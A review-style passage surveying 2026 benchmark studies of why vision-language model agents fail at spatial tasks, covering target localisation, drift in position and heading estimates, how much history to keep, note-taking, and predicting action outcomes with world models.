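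Small size explains only some of the errors. Models were 10.7 percentage points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter. Icons may be hard partly because the model has to recognise which one stands for the requested action, as well as locate it.

Some apparent failures of localisation occur because a model gives coordinates on a different scale from the one the scoring program expects. PointerBench instructed models to answer in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a 0 to 1000 scale. A target halfway down an image 768 pixels high is at pixel 384, but at 500 on that scale. Scoring 500 as a pixel position puts the answer 116 pixels too low. Gemini therefore scored 3.1%, which rose to 78.1% when Sacco and colleagues converted its answers to pixels. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%.

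A test of spatial relations measures finding a target separately from understanding the instruction. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, had 19 models click one of two candidate elements, which the instruction identified by its relation to a third, such as the element to the left of a certain button. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the correct element about 31% of the time. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of clicks hit neither candidate. When a click hit a candidate, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for relations such as left and right or nearest and farthest, but accuracy was close to chance for inside versus outside and visible versus hidden.

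Jahin and Parvez then drew numbered marks on the two candidates and let the models name a mark instead of writing coordinates. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. Guessing between two marks would give 50%, and correcting for that leaves GPT-5 at 74%. OS-Atlas, a model specialised in screens, rose from 10% to 52%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5 mostly understood the relations but failed to give the right coordinates, while OS-Atlas's result gives no evidence that it understood them.

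### Following and comparing many details

Models that can locate one described target may still fail when they have to inspect many places in turn. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to do this active observation and introduces a test for it, ActiveVision. Its 17 tasks include counting closed loops in a tangle of ropes, following a path through a maze, and finding small differences between two panels. A program draws each puzzle, so the exact answer is known, and an image generator then makes it look like a photograph.

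GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% without seeing any image, so Fable's three correct answers are hardly better than guessing without the image. Zhang and colleagues published these results in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6-Astra.

Models undercounted by larger margins as scenes became more crowded. When following a line, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none of the routes in 18 test runs was entirely correct. When comparing panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed.

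These tasks require more than localisation. To follow a rope, a model must find the next piece, remember which rope it was on and keep its place at every crossing. A person does this by looking back at the picture repeatedly, whereas a VLM usually receives the image once, as a fixed set of vectors. It can still use different vectors as it generates text.

Letting the models write and run image-processing code helped, but Fable 5 still reached only 50.6%, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The code worked well for matching shapes but badly for following lines. In one maze, the program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and found a path through it. The model accepted the result, even though the mistake was visible in the picture it had just produced.

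### Changing only what the model sees

To measure how much poor perception costs an agent, researchers have kept the task the same and changed what the model sees.

In VisGym, Wang and colleagues redrew four puzzles with keyboard characters so that a model could read the exact layout as text. In most of them, GPT-5 succeeded three to four times as often with text as with images, which suggests that its main difficulty had been reading the image rather than planning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one puzzle became easier, one became harder, and two changed little. The open-weight models did poorly with both images and text.

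The trend reversed for every model on one puzzle, in which the player moves matchsticks to correct an equation. The models did much better with the picture than with text. Wang and colleagues suspect that digits built out of keyboard characters were harder to read than drawn ones. Replacing an image with text therefore doesn't test perception alone, because the text itself may be easy or hard to read.

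Another VisGym experiment showed that models can mistake an unfinished puzzle for a finished one, an error that has little to do with coordinates. Models generally did better when they received a picture of the finished puzzle at the start, but on two puzzles GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse and often stopped too early. Wang and colleagues then showed Gemini pairs of unfinished and finished puzzles from these two tasks and asked whether the images were identical. Gemini wrongly classified 80% of the pairs from one puzzle and 57% from the other as identical, which would explain why it stopped early.

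Berman and colleagues varied the visual input for a simulated robot arm in the Embody suite. The most useful addition was a cursor on the image from the gripper's camera, which the model could move to any point to get the name and distance of the object there. The cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Colour-coded depth maps and overlays that outlined and labelled each object made little difference.

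The depth map also contained the distances, so the form of the information seems to matter. A model can apparently use an exact distance for a point it has chosen more easily than it can read that distance from a coloured picture. The cursor also displays the object's name, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from distance alone. A compass reading, which gives direction as a number, also helped models steer a walking robot.

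Visual aids can also mislead. In an informal trial with a real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of a crosshair at the centre of the robot's camera image and concluded that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model had correctly located the bin relative to the crosshair, but not relative to the robot's body.

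Berman and colleagues also replaced the images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they extracted less information from the images than Gemini's descriptions provided. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions. For these newer models, the images contained useful details that the descriptions left out.

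### The image encoder or the language model

A model may miss a target because the encoder doesn't pass on the target's exact position, or because the language model fails to use the information it receives. Experiments suggest that both failures occur.

Zooming in gives each object more squares, and therefore more vectors. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* zooms in on promising parts of a screenshot, which raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design software and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software. Encoding the whole screen had probably lost details that the model needed, but a close-up also removes distracting elements, which could explain part of the gain.

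Reasoning for longer adds no information to the image vectors, but it can still improve results. In tests by Sacco and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 51.6% without reasoning to 72.7% with a medium reasoning budget. If the encoder works the same way in both settings, the vectors already contained enough information to find the additional targets, and the language model failed to extract it when it answered immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less, rising from 68.7% to 72.2%.

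Training the vision encoder and the language model separately gives a more direct comparison of their contributions. Wang and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model on the VisGym tasks. Training both parts improved performance on most tasks, and the language model usually contributed more. Its contribution was largest when the agent could see only part of the scene or didn't know in advance what its actions would do. On a puzzle that involved putting zoomed-in views of a picture in order, most of the gain came from training the encoder.

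Earlier studies also disagree on where the loss occurs. Jahin and Parvez cite CV-Bench, a 2024 test that traced weak spatial skills to the encoder, and *Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 paper that attributed them to the way image vectors enter the language model. According to *Beyond Semantics*, the numbers in these vectors are so large that they mask the signal marking each vector's place in the image.

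### How much localisation explains

Poor localisation explains many failures of older models, and some failures of newer ones when the target is small or its distance matters. It explains fewer failures when a model must decide which of the objects it has found are relevant to the task.

*ROSE* (Wang, He et al., 2026) measured these two steps on the same images. Each image shows a grid of nearly identical symbols with a few odd ones. The models counted the odd symbols, listed the row and column of each, or listed only the odd symbols inside a region marked on the image. Only exactly right answers counted as correct.

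| | Count all | Locate all | Locate those in the region | Share of the total drop due to locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 37.7% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 84.3% | 21% |

Switching from counting to locating caused between a fifth and a third of the drop, and restricting the answer to the marked region caused the rest. Seeing the region's boundaries is itself a visual task, so poor localisation could still account for part of the rest.

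A second comparison removes that difficulty by giving the region as row and column numbers. Some regions contained no odd symbols, so the right action was to list nothing. Even when Qwen3.6-Plus correctly counted zero in such a region, it gave the required empty answer only 18.3% of the time. Poor localisation cannot explain this, because these regions had no odd symbols to locate. GPT-5.5 gave the right empty answer 93.6% of the time, so the problem is not common to all models.

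Results in navigation are similar. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding VLN*, trained a small VLM to write the image coordinates of landmarks into its reasoning and then choose a point on the floor for a path planner to reach. It completed 69.9% of routes in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The model chose the right action nearly twice as often when it had located the landmarks correctly, although difficult scenes could cause both kinds of error. Removing the landmark coordinates from its reasoning lowered success by only 3.8 percentage points. The model still had to choose a precise destination, so this drop measures the value of locating landmarks, not of localisation as a whole.

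Physical manipulation has the most failures that trouble locating objects does not explain. Mythos Preview still failed in two thirds of its attempts with the cursor. In the obstacle tasks by Maurya and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed most of the time even when it had the exact positions of the objects.

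## Keeping track of position and of what has changed

The second explanation of the gap is that a model's belief state, its estimate of where it and other things are, becomes less accurate as it moves. The model may then lose its way even if it locates everything in each image correctly. *Dual-Anchoring* (2026), which describes a method for agents that follow written routes, calls this loss of accuracy state drift. Researchers can examine it by having a model record its estimate as it moves, or by supplying part of the estimate, such as the direction the robot faces.

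### What a turn or a step changes

An agent moving across a floor has a position $(x, y)$ and a heading $\theta$. If it turns by $\Delta\theta$ and then walks a distance $d$, the new values are

$$\theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta, \qquad x' = x + d\cos\theta', \qquad y' = y + d\sin\theta'$$

When an agent turns in place, the positions of other objects relative to it change. After a quarter turn to the left, a table that was in front of it is on its right. The agent also has to remember the objects it has seen and update their positions when something moves them.

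A small error in heading causes a position error that grows with distance, because every later step is calculated from the heading. Suppose a model commands a turn of 90 degrees but the robot turns only 80. If the model calculates its position as if the turn were complete, its estimate is off by $2 \cdot 10 \cdot \sin 5° \approx 1.7$ metres after 10 metres of travel and by 3.5 metres after 20. By contrast, an error of 10 centimetres in the length of one step stays at 10 centimetres. A robot that travels round a square with 10-metre sides, and turns 5 degrees too little at each of the three corners, ends up 2.6 metres from its starting point, while the model's estimate places it back at the start. Anything the model adds to its map along the way also goes in the wrong place.

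*PoseVLN* (2026) reports how such errors relate to success for a navigation model trained to estimate its own movement. In tests on 1,839 simulated routes, the model succeeded 73% of the time on the 20% of routes with the smallest heading errors, around 8 degrees. Its success rate was 64% with errors around 31 degrees and 46% with errors around 69 degrees. Success therefore falls only slightly with moderate drift, perhaps because the model can still navigate by landmarks in view. Hard routes may also cause both the large errors and the failures.

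The same experiments included a simpler method that adds up the commanded movements. On routes without collisions, it succeeded slightly more often than the learned estimate (69.5% against 68.2%). On routes with more than ten collisions, it succeeded 12.3% of the time, against 23.5% for the learned estimate. A robot pushing against a wall does not move as commanded, so adding up its commands gives the wrong position.

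People correct this kind of drift by recognising places they have been before. Models do this badly when they see a place from a new angle. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) showed models an artificial landscape, then asked them to pick it out of four options after the camera had moved around it. GPT-5.6 was right in 31% of trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 39%, where guessing would give 25%. At a rotation of 135 degrees, models scored below chance, while a human observer scored 85%. An agent most needs this ability when it walks back along a corridor, because it then sees everything from roughly the opposite side.

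### Maps that models write down

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed study of models' belief states. In its test, a model explores three connected rooms containing 12 objects. For at most 20 steps, it can turn by multiples of 90 degrees, walk to an object it sees, and look. It then answers questions about the layout, such as what it would see from a given object's position. Each set of rooms has two versions, one that shows images and one that describes each view in words, such as "front-left and near".

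| Average score on the questions | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted exploration | Images, own exploration | Images, scripted exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 86.5% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Humans | 86.7% | – | 96.4% | – |

Both models did better in the scripted condition, where a simple program chose the route and the model only received the resulting views. When it chose its own route, GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each new door and leave rooms half explored. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly in both versions, so their difficulty was in building a correct map.

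To see where map-building went wrong, the researchers had the models write out a map at every step, giving each object's position and facing direction. With images, the models placed newly seen objects fairly well, scoring 72% and 69%, but got their facing direction right only 34% and 44% of the time. With text, they got the facing direction right almost 100% of the time.

From one step to the next, the estimated position of a previously seen object on the model's map stayed as accurate or improved in only 56% of checks for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini, compared with 68% for both in the text version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overwrite correct entries with wrong ones. The measure supports a slightly weaker claim, that the models failed to keep good estimates. Their maps need not have got steadily worse, because a model that estimated every position afresh at each step, with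 no worsening on average, would also score 50% or a little more.

The models tracked their own heading well, scoring 93% and 99%. But every turn in this test is an exact multiple of 90 degrees, so the error in the worked example above cannot arise.

In a further experiment, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and sent the models back to find the changes. In the text version, both models found nearly all the changes. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68% on finding moved objects and 14% on finding turned ones, while Gemini scored 83% and 24%. For 69% of the turned objects, GPT-5.2 repeated the old facing direction, which Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. Some of this may be due to poor visual perception, since a model that cannot tell which way a chair faces is less likely to correct the direction it recorded earlier.

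*Denser Input, Worse Agent* (ICML 2026) examines why models do worse with images than with matching text descriptions, even though the images contain more information. It identifies two separate bottlenecks. The first is perception, mainly of which way objects face, and it affects only models that work from images. The second is drift in the belief state, which occurs at comparable rates in text-only and visual models. Zhang and colleagues' scores for positions roughly agree with this finding on drift. Their scores for facing directions were far less stable with images (62% to 65%) than with text (91% to 97%), but this may reflect poor perception, since a model that never saw the direction clearly has no firm estimate to keep.

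The same paper tried to repair both faults by using separate agents for perception and storing the results in a map outside the model. The maps improved for all three frontier models in the study, but the answers improved only above a certain level of model capability. Below that level, the better map made no difference or made the answers worse. The paper attributes this to coverage, the share of objects that made it onto the map, which depends on where the agent chose to look. Even an accurate map cannot help answer questions about objects it omits. Three models are too few to show where the capability threshold lies.

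### Walking with a compass

Turns are less exact on a walking robot. In Embody's navigation suite, the model steers a simulated four-legged robot by setting its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, while a pretrained policy moves the legs. The model must work out from the camera how far the robot has turned.

Berman and colleagues tested a compass, which adds the robot's heading in degrees to each image as text. It raised the score of every configuration they tried. A crosshair and a coloured depth map had almost no effect. A camera that followed the robot from behind raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. This view helped mainly on tasks where the model has to track its own position over time. The researchers conclude that models mostly need better orientation, and that giving a model its heading as text works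 better than showing it an image of the robot.

A compass removes the heading error, but the model must still remember distances and places, and models kept failing at tasks that relied heavily on this memory. In one task, the robot follows coloured markers along a winding path, the markers vanish, and it has to return to its starting point from memory. In another, invisible walls block the direct way to a visible goal, so the only evidence of a wall is that the robot stopped there earlier. Opus 4.6 scored 15% on the invisible walls task and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 3%, although Opus 4.7 had gained 11 points on returning home and 24 on noticing that a turn was incomplete. Noticing an error in the latest image and remembering an obstacle that no image shows seem to be different skills.

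Berman and colleagues also asked models to steer a real robot dog once around a circuit of office corridors, using only its camera. All of them failed, whatever harness they used. Some walked past the opening of a corridor. Others incorrectly estimated that they had already turned into the corridor and were well along it, then turned again and went the wrong way. The trials were informal, and the models date from July 2026 or earlier. Models did better at navigation in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test that November, but they had practised each task beforehand.

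### How much of the past to keep

At each step, a harness can resend the model every past image and action, or only the most recent ones. A longer history contains more evidence about the layout and what earlier actions did, yet it lowered success in several experiments.

In VisGym, Wang and colleagues varied how much history four models were given on four tasks: a maze seen from above, a sliding-block puzzle, rotating a matchstick, and reaching a point with a robot arm. The models received the current turn alone, the last two turns, the last four, or the full history. On average, success rose up to about four turns and fell with the full history, but the effect varied by model and task. Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of a longer history in the maze but did steadily worse with one on the sliding blocks. GPT-5 benefited from more history on the matchstick task, where the model can learn how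 far a command will move the stick only from earlier attempts.

HumanCLAW varied words and images separately. In this test a simulated human body has to find a piece of furniture, walk up to it and, in some episodes, sit down. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1, found the target in 64.9% of episodes but reached it in only 42.4%. Li and colleagues then varied the history for a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, over 100 episodes:

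| History supplied | Target found | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| No text, current image | 65% | 11% |
| Text of the last 10 steps, current image | 58% | 27% |
| Text of the last 100 steps, current image | 56% | 26% |
| Text of the last 10 steps, 5 images | 55% | 28% |
| Text of the last 10 steps, 10 images | 53% | 13% |

The text history records what the model saw, thought and did at earlier steps. Giving the model some of this history more than doubled the number of targets it reached, but giving it ten times as much brought no further improvement. Giving it ten images instead of one halved the number. Finding the target depended much less on the history, as one would expect, since the current image can show the target.

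In Embody, Berman and colleagues shortened the interaction history that models could see while handling objects with a robot arm. They kept the first ten turns, because models forgot basic conventions without them, plus either the last 12 or the last six turns. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse with the shorter history. Some weaker models improved, and Mythos Preview, usually the strongest model, showed no significant decline.

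One explanation is that old images distract the model. They resemble the current one, so the model may act on an outdated view. If so, a shorter history should help, as it did on average in VisGym and with the ten images in HumanCLAW. The other explanation is that models cannot learn much from distant experience, so losing it does no harm. Shortening the history should then change nothing, which is what happened with most models in Embody. Berman and colleagues combine the two explanations for weaker models, which they think learn nothing from the distant past and are confused by it. They suspect that Opus 4.6 was still learning what to do from earlier turns, while Mythos Preview did not need to.

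Another possibility is that these tasks require little memory of earlier images. Three of the four VisGym tasks show the whole scene in every image, and the objects a robot arm handles mostly stay in view. A test of memory has to require information that the current image doesn't show.

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, ActSpace-Bench, with some of the newest models. A model moves through photographs of real rooms for up to 40 steps and then answers questions about distances and directions. After every move, the harness reports the model's position relative to the start, so it cannot lose track of where it is. In one comparison, models answered from the same random walk twice, once with all the views and once with only the first image and the last eight. All six commercial models did better with all the views, by between 7.5 and 23.6 percentage points.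 Old images are clearly useful to these models when the answer depends on them. However, the models received all the views at once and only had to answer, so the result does not rule out that old images distract a model while it is acting.

When models explored for themselves, the harness again kept only the first image and the last eight. Four of the six beat a random walk with equal memory by 12 to 26 points, so they chose well where to look, unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' study nine months earlier. The models differed greatly in what they retained. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% on questions whose evidence was still in the prompt and 83% once the images had dropped out, while GPT-6.1 Terra fell from 78% to 26%. Terra's score fell mostly because it declined to answer 71% of the questions in the second group; it scored 89% on the rest. When asked for a map, Terra could place 91%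 of the objects whose images remained but only 15% of those whose images had dropped out. Opus most likely retained information from the dropped images as text.

### Keeping notes

If models retain information from text better than from images, a harness could make the model write down what it sees. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with giving the model its full history. Models had to explore 16 simulated buildings and choose the safest room in each for people to gather in. In one condition, a program stored the model's list of rooms and objects and showed it again at every step, along with the current image and a record of the last three steps. In the other, the model received all past images and replies but no stored list, and had to produce the list from memory. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and roughly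 estimates the share of all objects that were correctly listed.

| | Condition | Objects seen | Seen objects on the final list | All objects on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Notes | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | Full history | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Notes | 57% | 77% | 44% |
| | Full history | 78% | 43% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Notes | 59% | 64% | 38% |
| | Full history | 76% | 59% | 45% |
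| Seven open-weight models | Notes | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| | Full history | 42% | 29% | 12% |

Every model listed more of what it had seen when it had notes. Among the open-weight models, a little over half of the loss without notes came from objects they never wrote down, and the rest from objects they wrote down and later dropped. Models forgot more in larger buildings.

But notes also changed how the models explored. With notes, Sonnet and Sol each stopped in 74% of episodes while rooms were still unvisited and steps remained. With the full history, Sonnet did so in 21% of episodes and Sol in 10%. Sol therefore listed fewer objects when it had notes. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* found the same pattern in a different test with a simpler kind of map, where better records did not improve the result when the agent looked at less. La Malfa and colleagues ran Sonnet and Sol without reasoning to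 save money, so both might explore more thoroughly in normal use.

It may also matter whether the model builds the map itself. Wong (2026), in *State Design Matters*, found that a spatial map helped models because they had to build it, and that supplying the same information ready-made did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with scores jumping to 95% when they supplied the true map. Their questions were about the layout itself, so the model could read the answers almost directly from the map. In Wong's tasks the model had to keep acting, and building the map made it do spatial reasoning that a finished map did not prompt.

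Knowing the camera's exact position does not guarantee a precise map. In *SpatialScout-V2* (2026), agents chose viewpoints in 100 real homes, received the exact position of every camera, and estimated the objects' 3D positions. Their maps were imprecise even when they included most of the objects. What looks like an unstable belief is therefore partly difficulty in judging distance from pictures.

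Most of these tests also supply the agent's exact position, which a real robot's sensors do not. When La Malfa and colleagues let the reported position drift, as it does on a small wheeled robot, Gemini's errors in locating objects grew by 60%, and those of Sonnet and Sol by about 12%. *SpaceVLN* (2026), a navigation agent that builds a spatial memory as it moves, guided a physical robot from a hallway to a cabinet in an exhibition room despite drift in the robot's motion. However, instructions with many relative turns, such as repeated lefts and rights, could still make the agent lose track of its heading and go the wrong way.

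## Predicting what an action will do

The third explanation of the gap is that vision-language models have weak world models, meaning that they predict the consequences of actions badly. An agent may know exactly where everything is and still not know what will happen when it pushes, drops or opens something.

### Predicting forward and inferring backward

Knowledge of how actions change the world can take two forms:

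$$\text{forward: } f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{inverse: } g(s_t, s_{t+1}) = a_t$$

The forward function $f$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Given a closed fridge and the action "open the fridge", it returns an open fridge. The inverse function takes two states and returns the action that led from one to the other. When an action has several possible outcomes, $f$ gives the probability of each.

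An agent that has to choose an action needs the forward function, because none of the outcomes has happened yet. It can compare the candidates by

$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a} V\big(f(s_t, a)\big)$$

where $V$ rates how useful a state is for the task. The inverse function can also suggest an action if the agent fills in the state it wants as $s_{t+1}$. But the agent must then know which states one action can reach, and that is forward knowledge again. The formula also shows that a choice can go wrong in two ways: the agent may predict the wrong outcome, or it may predict the right one and misjudge its value.

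### Testing both directions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ENACT*, tested both directions with the same material. They took recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and picked out images between which something had changed, such as a fridge door opening. Each of the 8,972 questions uses three to ten of these images and a written list of the changes between them. In the forward task, the model sees the first image and the changes in order, and has to sort the other images. In the inverse task, it sees the images in order and has to sort the changes. The scores give the share of neighbouring steps that fit together:

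| | Task | 3 images | 6 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Forward | 84.6% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| | Inverse | 86.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Forward | 86.1% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| | Inverse | 87.9% | 70.0% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forward | 65.7% | 30.5% | 20.2% |
| | Inverse | 73.3% | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| Humans | Forward | 93.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| | Inverse | 92.1% | 94.3% | 96.3% |

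Nearly all of the 30 models did better on the inverse task. Gemini's advantage on that task grew from 2 points with three images to 20 points with ten. People scored above 90% at every sequence length, so the models fell further behind them as the sequences got longer.

Part of the difference between the tasks may come from how much searching they require. When ten images are in order, a model has nine changes to read. When they are shuffled, it may have to compare the first image with nine others to find the next one, then that image with the remaining eight, and so on, for up to 45 comparisons. With three images, there are two changes to read in order and up to three comparisons to make when shuffled. The forward task therefore becomes relatively harder as sequences get longer, even for a model that predicts as well as it explains. Guessing also works less well on long sequences, because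 a random order puts each change in its right place half the time with three images but one time in nine with ten.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 80% of GPT-5's errors were changes it had missed or invented. This figure is little help in explaining the errors, because the researchers inferred them from the order the model chose. A change in the wrong place counts as missing from its true step and as invented at the step where the model put it, which is why the two kinds of error were exactly equal in the inverse task, at 41.8% each.

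More realistic rendering made no significant difference, so image quality does not seem to be the problem. But unusual camera setups did lower scores. Raising the camera half a metre above eye level lowered GPT-5 mini's forward score by 13 points, and wide-angle lenses lowered its scores on both tasks.

*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 8,795 four-option questions about single steps in recordings of real robot arms. For state prediction, the model sees an image and an action and picks the resulting image. For action inference, it sees the images before and after and picks the action. The best of 34 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4% overall, against 95.6% for humans. It scored 63.7% on inference and 53.2% on prediction. Across all the models, scores averaged 4.3 points higher on inference than on prediction.

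Gemini's lead on inference depended on how the question described the action. It was about 9 points when the action was a goal, such as "close the microwave", and 22 points when the action was a list of seven numbers. Gemini had no lead when the action was a motion described in words, such as "move along positive X direction". This was the hardest form for models in general, especially when it involved rotation.

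Scores on the numerical questions probably overstate how well models infer actions. Claude Opus 4 picked the right list of numbers 72% to 74% of the time but the right everyday goal only 44% to 57% of the time. Bao and colleagues made the wrong lists by editing the right one, for example by reversing a direction or removing the largest movement, so a model could find the original by comparing the four lists, without reading the motion from the images. Both studies are still evidence of a weakness in prediction, but a smaller one than their headline figures suggest, and in models from 2025 or earlier.

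### Packing, puzzles and physics games

Prediction matters more when an early action limits what the agent can do later. *From Perception to Action* (Wu, Song et al., February 2026) introduces CHAIN, a benchmark of 109 such tasks. In 77 of them, the model must pack blocks of different shapes into a container without leaving gaps. In the other 32, it must take apart or assemble interlocking puzzles, in which one piece can often move only after another has been moved out of the way. The model names a piece by its colour and chooses a move, which the simulator carries out, so the tasks don't test motor skill.

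GPT-5.2 came first among the 16 models. It solved 24 of the 77 packing tasks: all ten easy ones, 11 of the 20 medium ones and three of the 47 hard ones. It also solved one of the 32 puzzles, and no model solved more than one.

On the puzzles, many models could not find the first piece to move, even when they saw part of the internal structure, and tried pieces almost at random. This could be a failure to see how the pieces fit together as much as a failure to predict. The packing errors are clearer evidence of poor prediction. Most models placed the easy blocks first and found later that the other blocks no longer fit in the remaining space. *CHAIN*, the project website by Lan, Song and colleagues, shows agents that then had to remove blocks and plan again, or that reached a dead end after several moves that each looked reasonable.

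Wu and colleagues also had models write out a whole solution from a single picture. GPT-5.2's success rate at packing fell from 31.2% to 9.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 26.0% to 9.1%. Much of the models' earlier success apparently depended on making a move and looking at the result, though the loss of the extra camera views in this condition may account for some of the drop.

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues) tested 17 models on six physics games and simulators. In most of the games, it numbered the movable objects or drew a grid over the picture to make localisation easier. It also simplified the actions. In PHYRE, for example, the model places a ball of one of five sizes in one of 25 squares to try to make the objects collide in the right way.

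| | Random actions | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE (within ten attempts) | 7.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 41.2% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

On the first attempt at PHYRE, every model succeeded less than 4% of the time. In Cut the Rope, where the player guides a sweet into a monster's mouth, models often cut a rope before the sweet had gathered enough speed. In Angry Birds, they failed to predict how the first bird's impact would change the structure for the next bird.

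Xu and colleagues found that a model could describe the outcome it wanted correctly and still choose an action that did not produce it. A correct description can be far too vague to act on. Without air resistance, a projectile launched at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ over level ground travels a distance

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A launch that is 10% too fast therefore goes 21% too far. "The bird will fly in an arc towards the tower" is true of both the hit and the miss.

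A model can score high without predicting well. In a billiards simulator, one model potted the ball every time by hitting it as hard as possible along the most direct path. The simulator had no randomness, so a shot that had worked once kept working. None of the models planned with the game's finer physics, such as using spin to set up the next shot.

Asking models to write down a prediction before acting did not reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4's success rate on PHYRE from 7.2% to 13.3%, but lowered it from 71.7% to 51.3% on I-PHYRE, a game about removing blocks at the right moment. GPT-o3 did slightly worse with predictions in both games. These results cover only prompting, not training a model to predict before it acts.

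### A route fixed in advance

An agent that cannot look while it moves has to rely entirely on prediction, as in the open-loop hallway task by Berman and colleagues. Models generally struggled on their first try, but all improved after practice runs on the same course. Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single run, while the Opus models needed several.

On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a specific sequence of commands and are not yet general planners.

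A practice run shows how far the robot moves in response to a command, which the map does not. In a hallway with one corner, a model can correct two distances and a turn and then reuse them. The failures on the hard course are weaker evidence of poor prediction, because a small heading error can ruin a long walk without a camera even if the model predicts the effect of each command almost correctly.

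### Adding a separate world model

If an agent predicts poorly, a second model, called a world model, can make the predictions. The agent first proposes several candidate actions, and the world model predicts what each would lead to, as text or as an image. A judge, often another VLM, compares the predictions and picks one action, which is the only one the agent executes. To look further ahead, the agent proposes a follow-up action in each predicted state and the world model predicts again. Following three candidates for three steps each takes nine predictions for every action executed.

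A false prediction of success can cause errors in every step that follows. Long, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. They replaced ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, with a language model that predicted the results of an agent's commands. The agent completed 97% of tasks in this simulation, but only 3% succeeded when they replayed its commands in the real ALFWorld. The same agent succeeded 93% of the time when it worked in ALFWorld directly.

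In one episode, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that ALFWorld does not accept, but the language model predicted that the command had worked. The agent carried on as if the box were in place. Later predictions were consistent with this mistake, so nothing in the simulation revealed that the agent was still holding the box.

Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, gives the language model a reference book compiled from recordings of past episodes, and a list of facts about the current episode that it updates after each action. In the tissue box episode, Trace2Env correctly predicted that the command would do nothing, and the agent then found the right command. Success in the simulation fell to 88%, but success on replay rose to 85%. In a second environment, of science experiments, replay success rose from 45% to 60%.

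These simulations ran for whole episodes without real feedback. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead is less affected by prediction errors, because a real observation replaces the prediction after every action. A false prediction can still make the agent choose the wrong action or stop too early.

### Perfect predictions that barely helped

If weak prediction were the main obstacle, perfect predictions should make an agent much better. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 360 everyday computer tasks and 169 tasks in scientific software. Each task came with a tutorial, either one that people had found online and checked or one that Gemini 3.8 Flash had written. The agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge chose one.

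The researchers varied the information the judge received about the future. In one condition, it was given only the proposed actions. In another, it was also given a language model's predictions. In a third, it was given real screenshots of what followed each candidate action. To get these, the researchers saved the computer's state, carried out each candidate, recorded the screen and restored the saved state. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B looking two steps ahead, with a limit of 50 steps on the everyday tasks.

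| What the judge saw | Everyday tasks, no tutorial | Everyday tasks, tutorial | Scientific software, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% | 40.2% |
| Predictions in text | 49.4% | 51.5% | 37.5% |
| Real future screenshots | 50.6% | 57.7% | 40.4% |

The tutorial helped far more than knowledge of the future. Once agents had the tutorial, the real screenshots made no significant difference, and the text predictions either made no difference or made performance worse.

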